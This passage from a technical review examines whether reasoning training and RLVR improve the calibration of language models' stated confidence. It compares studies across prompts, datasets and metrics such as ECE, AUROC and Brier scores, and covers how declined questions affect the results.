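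The evidence that reinforcement learning improves calibration also depends partly on the prompt. DeepCoder was better calibrated than R1-Distill-14B on all four reasoning benchmarks when it gave its confidence with the answer, but worse on all four when it gave its confidence in a second turn. Skywork kept its advantage over R1-Distill-32B on three of the four in the second turn. DeepCoder is therefore an exception to Zeng and colleagues' claim that models trained with reinforcement learning were consistently the best calibrated on reasoning benchmarks, whatever the prompt.

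### Prompt style

Mei and colleagues tried four prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. One asked only for an answer and a confidence, one also told the model to analyze the question step by step, one asked for a confidence at every step, and one asked for five guesses. Averaged over the models, accuracy and calibration varied little between prompts. The researchers think this is because instructions to think step by step help ordinary models by making them reason, which reasoning models do anyway.

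This doesn't conflict with Zeng and colleagues' results, because all four prompts asked for the confidence in the same response as the answer. In both studies, rewording such a request had little effect.

Asking for five guesses affected the models differently, which the averages don't show. It lowered calibration error for R1, Gemini and o3-mini while leaving their accuracy about the same, but made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated. Mei and colleagues suggest that considering false candidates may have led Claude to switch to wrong answers. The improvement in the other three fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that R1-Distill became overconfident when they removed the alternatives from its reasoning.

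### Review by a fresh copy

In their second-pass experiment, Mei and colleagues had fresh copies of o3-mini, R1 and Claude review reasoning on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. With a neutral prompt, they asked the reviewer to think about the reasoning and state its confidence in the answer. With a stricter prompt, they asked it to find flaws, and with the strictest, they also hid the original confidence.

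Averaged over the models, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse and the two stricter prompts improved it, especially on SimpleQA. The gains came from o3-mini and R1. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. The researchers say this may be due to details of Claude's closed implementation, but o3-mini's implementation is also closed.

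On SimpleQA, R1 became much more overconfident when Zeng and colleagues asked it to reflect on its solution, but less overconfident when Mei and colleagues asked it to find flaws. Mei and colleagues' neutral prompt also raised average ECE on SimpleQA. Rereading an answer doesn't seem to produce doubt unless the model is prompted to doubt it.

In one example, all three models got an organic chemistry question from GPQA wrong. o3-mini first stated 95% confidence, and its reviewer gave 95% with the neutral prompt, 75% when asked for flaws, and 80% when asked for flaws without seeing the original figure. Claude first stated 90%, and all three of its reviews found nothing seriously wrong and gave 95%.

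o3-mini's reviewer was right to lower the confidence, but it hadn't found the mistake. It complained that the reasoning skipped details of the reaction mechanism, and it still called the wrong option plausible. A reviewer can make the same complaint about a correct solution. If it does so often, an overconfident model's ECE will improve although its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. There is a hint of this on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate and the strictest prompt slightly raised ECE. The experiment measured calibration error but not AUROC, so it can't settle the question.

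### Stated confidence and the answer's token probabilities

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can use them to estimate its confidence without asking for it. The table compares the average probability of the answer's tokens with the confidence that Damani and colleagues' RLVR models stated.

| Trained on | Tested on | Stated confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE | Answer probability, AUROC | Answer probability, ECE |
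|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Big-Math | Three math datasets | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

On HotpotQA, the model was right 63% of the time, so an ECE of 0.36 implies that it gave its answers an average probability of about 99%. As in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, the model had usually settled on its answer while reasoning, before writing it out.

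Small differences between probabilities just below 100% still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a developer could use some graded answers to convert the probabilities into realistic ones. For example, the developer might find that answers at 99.9% are right 80% of the time and those at 97% are right 40% of the time. This wouldn't work with the stated confidence, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

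The advantage mostly disappeared outside HotpotQA, and the answer probability was almost useless on mathematics. One possible reason is that Damani and colleagues required HotpotQA answers to match the reference exactly. When a model splits its probability between two wordings, whichever it writes has a lower probability, and the grader may well reject that wording. Some of the 0.72 may reflect this uncertainty about wording. A math answer usually has one obvious form, which the model copies from the end of its reasoning.

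### How an internal signal becomes a stated number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence mostly reflects how probable the answer's tokens were. The tests mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions without a chain of thought and chose its confidence from a list of classes. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token, explained 38% when read just after the answer.

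The researchers then changed these activations to see which ones affected the stated confidence. In one experiment, they took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had less effect. In another experiment, they blocked the model's attention to the question and answer while it stated its confidence, which made hardly any difference.

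Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer right after writing it, before any request for confidence, and retrieves that evaluation later. This would help explain why asking for a percentage rather than a probability makes so little difference. A second turn is different because the model can write new reasoning and evaluate that too. The findings largely held for the reasoning model Magistral Small. In that model, information about confidence was also spread through the chain of thought, so erasing it at the line break had little effect.

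*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also studied Gemma 3 27B and found that stated and token-based confidence were partly independent. Activations from just before the model answered a multiple-choice question greatly improved predictions of each measure over those based on the other measure alone. This suggests that both measures leave out some of what the model has computed about its chances of being right.

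In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trace where some of that information gets lost. They had a model answer factual questions and then write a confidence score. At each layer, they translated the activations into the digit the model would have written if processing had stopped there. By the last layer, the digits were mostly high for both right and wrong answers.

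Guo and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. After training, the model gave low confidence digits to many wrong answers and somewhat lower digits than before to right ones. Training changed the probabilities of the confidence digit but had little effect on the reasoning before it or on the overall arrangement of the activations. They conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability, and that training improved how it turned this signal into a number.

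The similarity of the activations is only indirect evidence for this, since a small new signal might not change their overall arrangement much. A detector trained on the original model's activations provides better evidence. It caught 86% of the wrong answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. The original model therefore contained information about its mistakes that its stated confidence did not reflect.

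Guo and colleagues did not elicit this information by using P(True), which asks the untrained model whether its own answer is true. ECE barely improved, from 0.357 to 0.340. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 39.7%, but since ECE barely changed, confidence in many right answers must have fallen too.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They used two small instruction-tuned models, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step. The researchers replaced each confident wrong answer with the right one and recorded which parts of the network responded. In some cases the replacement lowered the model's confidence, and the researchers used these cases to find the parts that inflate it.

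A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Adjusting ten of them lowered ECE on the trivia set PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, a slightly weaker adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger adjustment almost certainly made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither model was trained to reason at length, and a long chain of thought might involve other components.

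### Hedging in ordinary prose

Most chatbot users judge the model's certainty from phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" and never ask for a number. Researchers can ask for such phrases directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) asks for a one-sentence answer and tells the model to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging this answer". *MetaFaith* (2025) has the model draft an answer, consider how certain it is, and revise the wording to match.

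Researchers have to turn the wording back into a number before they can compare it with anything else. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives the sentence to several language models, along with phrases whose confidence people have rated, and tells them to judge only the wording, not whether the claim is true. But readers disagree about what hedges mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably read as 30% confidence and another as 70%. It suggests treating a hedge as a range of possible readings instead of a single average.

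*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in a claim, adds a phrase expressing that level of confidence, and fine-tunes the model on the results. The phrase for any confidence up to 10% is "It is impossible", which a reader would probably take to mean something closer to zero.

For reasoning models, the main evidence comes from Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They split each chain of thought into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this rating $D$ with an estimate $C$ of the model's internal confidence in the step:

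$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

A step that sounds 90% certain when the internal estimate is 60% scores 0.7. The researchers estimated $C$ in three ways. The first used token probabilities, the second combined them with the model's activations, and the third sampled ten continuations from the same point and counted how many agreed with the original step.

In their most controlled comparison, Gani and colleagues took instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and compared each with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned models hesitated and corrected themselves more, and on SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.96 to 0.58 for Qwen. Their internal confidence, as estimated from activations, rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.93 for Qwen. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models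 sound more cautious than they are. The training was distillation, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

A model can score high on this measure without being well calibrated. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored well because it sounded certain and its internal estimates were also high, but a model that is confidently wrong would score well for the same reason.

The internal estimates are also questionable. A model can be almost certain that the next words should be "Wait, maybe", and its token probabilities will then be high even though those words express doubt. The token-based estimate also has no natural scale. The researchers divided it by eight and capped it at 1, so its distance from the decisiveness rating depends partly on that choice. The estimates also disagreed considerably. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the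 token-based estimate but only 0.10 with agreement among samples.

The prompts used to get ordinary models to match their wording to their confidence made almost no difference to these scores in reasoning models. Reasoning models did hedge somewhat more on harder questions. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 got 63% of AIME problems right, with a decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it got 6% right and its decisiveness fell to 0.68.

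The doubts in a chain of thought affect the confidence a model states afterward. When Yoon and colleagues deleted the hedges from R1-Distill's reasoning, the model became more overconfident. Much less is known about the wording of the final answer, because Gani and colleagues rated only the reasoning, and they note that earlier work on hedging covered only non-reasoning models. A reasoning model could express doubts for several pages, state 65% confidence if asked, and still write a final answer without hedges. Someone who read only that answer would think the model was far more certain than its reasoning or stated confidence suggests.

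## Whether better calibration is only higher accuracy

Two studies can ask models for their confidence in the same way and still report different expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE also depends on how many answers are right. Reasoning training usually makes models more accurate, so if ECE falls after training, the model may have become better at judging its answers, or it may just be making fewer mistakes.

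If a model always states 95% confidence, raising its accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers its ECE from 0.55 to 0.15. The AUROC stays at 0.5 because the stated confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier score also improves, from 0.54 to 0.18, so it doesn't reveal this problem either.

The lower ECE still helps users, because someone who trusts a stated confidence of 95% will be misled less often. But it doesn't help them find the remaining mistakes, and the improvement disappears on harder questions, where accuracy drops but stated confidence stays at 95%.

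Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this argument to models whose confidence varies. Let $a$ be accuracy, $\mu_1$ the average confidence in right answers and $\mu_0$ the average confidence in wrong ones. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If a model's stated confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, its ECE is 0.49 at 40% accuracy and 0.13 at 80%. Its confidence partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but doesn't do so any better as ECE falls.

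### Accuracy and ECE across datasets

Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much like the model that always says 95%. For each model, they averaged accuracy and ECE over four prompts, then correlated the two across five datasets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and nearly as strong for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A model that always states the same high confidence would also have a correlation of −1, because each extra point of accuracy would lower its ECE by a point.

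Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the weakest correlation, −0.69, and was the best calibrated overall. Mei and colleagues say that a well-calibrated model would have a correlation near zero, because it would lower its confidence on harder datasets and its ECE would stay small. But a correlation near zero doesn't imply good calibration, since a model overconfident by 30 points on every dataset would also have no correlation. Each correlation is also calculated from only five datasets.

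Yang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when comparing pairs of models. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy correlated with the difference in ECE at −0.67. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also finds that accuracy and calibration tend to improve together, though the relationship is far from perfect. Accuracy therefore explains much of the variation in ECE but not all of it.

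### One training run that supports both sides

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO training with a plain correctness reward. The table averages their results over five sets of math problems. Accuracy differs slightly between the two kinds of confidence, probably because only one of the prompts asks the model to state its confidence.

| Kind of confidence | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
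|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |
| Token-based | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token-based | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

One could argue that RLVR improves calibration because ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, or that it worsens calibration because AUROC also fell for both and token-based PCE rose.

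The improvement in the calibration of stated confidence comes entirely from higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by 11 points, so ECE would have fallen by 0.11 if average stated confidence had stayed the same. It fell by only 0.063, which implies that average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95%. By the same calculation, confidence rose on all five sets of problems. On AIME 2024, it rose from about 79% to 92%, although the model still solved only 40% of the problems.

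AUROC for stated confidence also fell on all five sets. On MATH-500 it dropped to 0.475, slightly worse than chance. This is better evidence of harm than PCE, but changes in accuracy can affect AUROC too. Suppose a model makes some mistakes at 60% confidence and others at 95%, and training corrects only the ones at 60%. The remaining mistakes are all at 95%, so AUROC can fall even though the model's confidence in those answers hasn't changed.

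The token-based results are harder to interpret, partly because the PCE figures don't fit the published definition. Also, given the accuracy and ECE in the table, average confidence after training can be at most about 85%, but the training curve ends above 98%. The curve must come from different answers or a different calculation.

Ma and colleagues also trained two other models with GRPO, and the results differed. Averaged over the same five sets, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 10 points but its ECE fell by only 0.07, so its average confidence probably rose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6 points of accuracy and its ECE fell by 0.08, slightly more than the accuracy gain would explain. Most of the excess came from one set, AMC 2024, where ECE fell from 0.670 to 0.492 while accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

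### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy directly. In one comparison, they gave the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy matched the other model's. In another, they kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In a third, both models rated the same answers, their own and each other's.

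These comparisons covered models of different sizes and the same models with more or less thinking. Each model stated its confidence in reply to a separate request that included its full response. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after reweighting | ECE where both modes were right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.396 |
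| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.474 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 54.1% | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 64.5% | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.317 |

Equalizing accuracy removes the considerable improvement in calibration that thinking seems to give the 8-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues call this a ranking reversal. For stated confidence, half or more of the comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes reversed in some settings.

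The larger model's ECE got worse with thinking even before any adjustment. Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for the same model on the same dataset. They asked for confidence in the same response as the answer. This may explain part of the conflict, because Zeng and colleagues found that asking afterward often made reasoning models more confident on factual questions. The two studies also graded answers differently. Yang and colleagues required answers to match an accepted wording exactly, while Yoon and colleagues had a language model grade them. Exact matching can mark correct answers wrong, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

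However, equalizing accuracy in this way can penalize a model for justified confidence. Suppose one model gets 40% of its answers right and always states 40% confidence, while another gets 80% right and always states 80%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to an accuracy of 40% leaves its stated confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.40 and it looks far worse calibrated than the weaker model.

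Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong has a similar problem. If the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does, then out of 100 questions, both are right on 40 and both are wrong on 20. Accuracy on those 60 questions is 67%, so the stronger model's 80% confidence is 13 points too high and the weaker model's 40% confidence is 27 points too low. Both models look miscalibrated because the selection depends on whether their answers were correct.

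The reversals therefore show that the lower ECE did not come from lower confidence, but they are not evidence that thinking harmed calibration, since a model that gets more answers right should be more confident.

Some of the reversals are also uncertain. For ECE, Yang and colleagues found at least one reversal in 86 of 120 combinations of models, dataset and kind of confidence. Only 31 remained when they required both the original difference and the adjusted one to be statistically clear.

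At least one reweighted result, for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA, appears to be an error. Going from low to high effort raised the model's accuracy from 56.6% to 74.2% and lowered its ECE from 0.197 to 0.092. Reweighting then raised the high-effort ECE to 0.343 and the high-effort Brier score from 0.127 to 0.337. But the published formula gives no answer a weight above 1.68, so the reweighted Brier score can't exceed 0.214. On questions with the same outcome at both effort levels, ECE was nearly the same (0.076 and 0.087).

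Thinking looks better when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, thinking lowered ECE from 0.119 to 0.074, and the advantage grew after reweighting. For Qwen3-32B, thinking made little difference on shared outcomes. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, but worsened the calibration of sequence probabilities in most of them.

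### Different starting points

Studies also disagree because they compare reasoning models with different baselines. An instruction-tuned model whose stated confidence is 85% when it solves only one problem in ten is easy to improve on. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than that model but worse calibrated than it was before reinforcement learning.

| Study | Starting model or comparison | Training or change tested | Kind of confidence | Main measures |
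|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning training of several kinds | Stated | ECE, Brier, AUROC |
| Zeng and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | Distillation | Stated | ECE, AUROC |
| Zeng and colleagues | R1-Distill models | Reinforcement learning on math or code | Stated | ECE, AUROC |
| Damani and colleagues | Base model Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | Stated | ECE, Brier, AUROC |
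| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with thinking off | RLVR | Stated and token-based | ECE, PCE, AUROC |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3 models | RLVR or supervised fine-tuning | Token-based | ECE |
| Yang and colleagues | The same model with less thinking | More thinking, no training | Stated, P(True) and agreement | ECE, Brier |

Zeng and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter models on factual questions that all three attempted. Their accuracies were between 17.1% and 17.5%, so accuracy can't explain the differences in ECE. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.591, R1-Distill 0.640, and Skywork, which adds reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, 0.600. Reinforcement learning therefore improved calibration compared with the distilled model, but only to about the level of the instruction-tuned one.

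Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the base model used by Damani et al. was badly overconfident before training. Ma et al. and Yaldiz et al. started from Qwen3 models that had already been through reasoning training, so their experiments measure the effect of additional RLVR.

### Results that accuracy cannot explain

Much of distillation's apparent benefit to calibration on hard mathematics comes from higher accuracy, although R1-Distill-32B's higher AUROC on AIME suggests that its confidence was also more informative. Higher accuracy also explains the fall in ECE when Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, and most of the fall after GRPO in Yaldiz and colleagues' study.

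Several results in favor of reasoning models are harder to explain by higher accuracy alone. Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on trivia even where the reasoning model was no more accurate, and Skywork was better calibrated on AIME than R1-Distill despite solving fewer problems. DeepSeek-R1 was also better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on factual questions that both attempted. Its ECE was 0.18 lower, which is more than its 7-point advantage in accuracy would explain, so it must also have been less confident.

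The life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues is also useful because the reasoning and chat models were almost equally accurate. Across the study's tests, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. This suggests that reasoning models rely less on a few habitual values, though finer figures aren't necessarily better.

By contrast, Damani and colleagues' RLVR model became more overconfident outside its training data while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy can't explain that result, though the different prompts might explain much of it. A higher share of right answers also can't by itself explain the fall in AUROC in Ma and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible with those that favor reasoning models. Most of the favorable results compare models after distillation or mixed training, while these two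 experiments isolate a correctness reward. The main exception among the favorable results is Skywork, whose developers started from a model that already reasoned at length.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would start with one base model and train it with RLVR alone, saving copies during training. A second run would distill long reasoning into the same base model, and a third would apply RLVR to the distilled model. The researchers would use the same confidence prompt for every copy and measure stated confidence, token-based confidence and agreement among samples on the same questions.

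The researchers would then need a fair way to compare copies with different accuracy. One option is to have each copy answer every question 64 times to measure its success rate on that question, then compare stated confidence on questions with the same success rate. If a copy solves a group of questions 40% of the time, its average confidence on them should be about 40%, whether it is the original model or the most accurate one. Unlike reweighting, this doesn't penalize a model for becoming justifiably more confident.

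The groups would contain different questions for different copies, because a better model finds fewer questions difficult. A second test could avoid this by having every copy rate its confidence in the same fixed set of answers, half of them wrong. Any change in ECE or AUROC would then have to come from the confidence ratings. This resembles Yang and colleagues' shared-answer comparison, but judging a given answer isn't quite the same task as judging one's own, so the experiment needs both tests.

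The researchers could add meta-d′, a related measure from psychology that estimates how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing it by a measure of task performance gives a ratio that is easier to compare between strong and weak models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to language models to study how the choice of confidence scale affects their answers. It also reports accuracy for every scale, since a change in accuracy could affect meta-d′.

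If RLVR only raises accuracy, later checkpoints will state roughly the same confidence on questions they solve 40% of the time as on questions they solve 80% of the time. If it teaches models to recognize their mistakes, the gap in confidence between those two groups of questions will grow during training, and ratings of the fixed answers will also improve. If it makes models overconfident, confidence will rise even on questions where accuracy doesn't change.

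## Mathematics compared with factual and open-domain questions

Long reasoning should make a model's confidence more informative in mathematics than in plain recall, because it lets the model test its answer. If a model solves an equation and gets 7, it can put 7 back into the equation, then lower its confidence or start again if the answer doesn't work. It has no such test when it is unsure of the year someone won a prize. It can try to recall the year again, but both attempts draw on the same weights, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

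Mathematical and factual questions overlap somewhat in how well a model can check its answers. A model asked when someone won a prize can reject a year if it remembers that the prize didn't exist yet, and a model can repeat an algebra mistake when it checks its work.

Yoon and colleagues' multiple-choice results support part of this argument. In both MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, every model they tested, ordinary or reasoning, had a higher AUROC on mathematical questions than on the others. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill scored 0.842 on mathematics and 0.654 on other subjects. Some of this difference comes from the answer options, which can show a model that its calculation is wrong.

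But ordinary Qwen2.5 showed nearly the same difference, 0.806 against 0.636. Excluding QwQ and Qwen3, whose figures are doubtful, reasoning training raised AUROC on MMLU-Pro by about 0.04 on average in both halves. On SuperGPQA it rose by 0.02 in mathematics and 0.03 elsewhere. Being able to check an answer seems to help any model that works step by step, and there is no sign in these results that reasoning training helps more in mathematics.

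### Factual questions and the models that stopped declining

Zeng and colleagues found a much sharper contrast between domains. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, with AUROC on AIME for comparison. The last column gives the number of questions each model declined to answer, out of about 4,900 in SimpleQA and FreshQA together.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | AIME AUROC | Questions declined |
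|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.670 | 1,136 |
| R1-Distill-14B (distilled) | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.847 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B (distilled, then RL) | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.873 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.695 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 | 0.813 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B (distilled, then RL) | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.928 | 63 |
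| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 | 0.798 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 | 0.942 | 81 |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation raised ECE on SimpleQA from 0.623 to 0.702, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 0.624. Zeng and colleagues call this a U-shaped path. Over the same two steps, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.928 on AIME but stayed at about 0.61 on SimpleQA. The AIME figure for Qwen2.5 is noisy because the model solved only about a tenth of 60 problems, but the other models show the same contrast. Reinforcement learning lowered Skywork's confidence on factual questions without making that confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

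DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515, and its higher accuracy explains less than half of that difference. But AUROC barely differed between the two models, so R1 was mostly just less confident, in right and wrong answers alike.

Models can also express low confidence by declining to answer, but the reasoning models almost stopped doing so. Qwen2.5-32B declined about half of the questions, while R1-Distill-32B and Skywork declined fewer than 2%. Nearly all of the drop came with distillation. The reasoning traces used for distillation nearly always end in an answer, which is a more likely cause than DeepSeek's use of a base model that had never learned to decline. Zeng and colleagues found the same drop in two models distilled from instruction-tuned versions. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 78,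 compared with 1,107 for its ordinary counterpart.

Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI study in which the reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions.

### What happens when only attempted questions count

Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only over the questions a model attempted, so a model that declines harder questions can look better calibrated than one that answers them, even if both know the same facts and state the same confidence. Suppose two such models attach 80% confidence to every answer they give, and would get 20% right on 50 fairly hard questions and 4% right on 50 harder ones. If one declines the harder half, its ECE is 0.60, while the other answers everything and has an accuracy of 12% and an ECE of 0.68.

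To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues split the factual questions into those that both kinds of model attempted and those that only the reasoning models attempted.

| Model | Attempted by both: accuracy | Attempted by both: ECE | Declined by the ordinary model: accuracy | Declined by the ordinary model: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.5% | 0.598 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-14B | 10.5% | 0.692 | 2.4% | 0.718 |
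| DeepCoder-14B | 10.0% | 0.684 | 2.8% | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.4% | 0.591 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 3.7% | 0.717 |
| Skywork-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 3.2% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 11.4% | 0.371 |

Across all the questions each model attempted, R1-Distill-32B's ECE was roughly 0.09 higher than Qwen2.5's. On the shared questions it was 0.05 higher, so the extra questions account for a little under half of the difference, and for most of it in Skywork's case. But among the 14-billion-parameter models, both reasoning models were clearly worse calibrated even on the shared questions.

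Qwen2.5-32B was right to decline the questions in the right-hand columns, since the reasoning models answered fewer than 4% of them correctly. R1-Distill's confidence still averaged about 75% on these questions, compared with about 81% on the shared questions. Its confidence therefore fell by 6 points while its accuracy fell by 14. DeepSeek-R1's confidence fell much more in line with its accuracy, dropping about 18 points, from 66% to 48%, while its accuracy fell by 23.

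Leaving out declined questions therefore gives the ordinary models no credit for saying "I don't know." If each such response counted as an answer with 0% confidence, Qwen2.5-32B's ECE over all the questions would be about 0.3, compared with about 0.67 for R1-Distill and 0.62 for Skywork. By that measure, reasoning training harmed calibration on factual questions far more than the published ECE suggests.

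Guessing was a reasonable response to the prompt, though, which asked for "your best guess along with a confidence score" and didn't mention declining. A model that guesses and states 5% confidence follows that instruction better than one that refuses to guess. The reasoning models' error was stating 75% confidence. The prompt's sample response also gave a confidence of 80%, which may have drawn some models toward that figure.

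### The conflict with TriviaQA

On TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were clearly better calibrated than non-reasoning models. The choice of models can't explain the conflict with the SimpleQA results, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-32B and Skywork.

Difficulty explains much of the difference in calibration error. These models answer over 70% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only about 6% of SimpleQA questions. In Yoon and colleagues' study, R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This matters little when most answers are right, but at 6% accuracy, even a model that always stated 55% confidence would have an ECE of 0.49. SimpleQA also has unusually many questions with a tempting wrong answer, because choosing questions that GPT-4 had missed favors them.

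Difficulty doesn't explain why the order of the models' confidence reversed. On NonambigQA, where Yoon and colleagues' models got about half the questions right, Qwen2.5's average confidence was about 81% and R1-Distill's was at most 69%. On the factual questions that both models attempted in Zeng and colleagues' study, R1-Distill was more confident by about 5 points. Harder questions should make both models less confident, but there is no obvious reason for them to make R1-Distill more confident than Qwen2.5.

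The reversal may be partly due to whether the models could decline to answer. Yoon and colleagues made sure that every response contained an answer and a confidence, so Qwen2.5 had to state a confidence on questions it would otherwise have declined, and its stated confidence tends to be high. Zeng and colleagues left such questions out of their scoring. But this difference can't explain why R1-Distill was more confident on the shared questions, because Qwen2.5 answered those when it could have declined, which should have made its confidence higher than usual.

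Yoon and colleagues also forced R1-Distill and Skywork to reason about their confidence before stating it, which Zeng and colleagues didn't do. Removing the forced passage barely changed R1-Distill's calibration on trivia, but the passage might matter more on questions that the model almost never gets right.

How the models state confidence is a better candidate explanation. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage. When R1-Distill could write any probability instead of choosing a class, it had little advantage over Qwen2.5 even on TriviaQA, so it isn't surprising that it falls behind on hard trivia. Running SimpleQA with Yoon and colleagues' prompt would test this directly.

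Because people are most likely to need a confidence figure for obscure facts, TriviaQA alone gives too favorable a picture of reasoning models. Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA also suggest this.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered, and the right response is to say so. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

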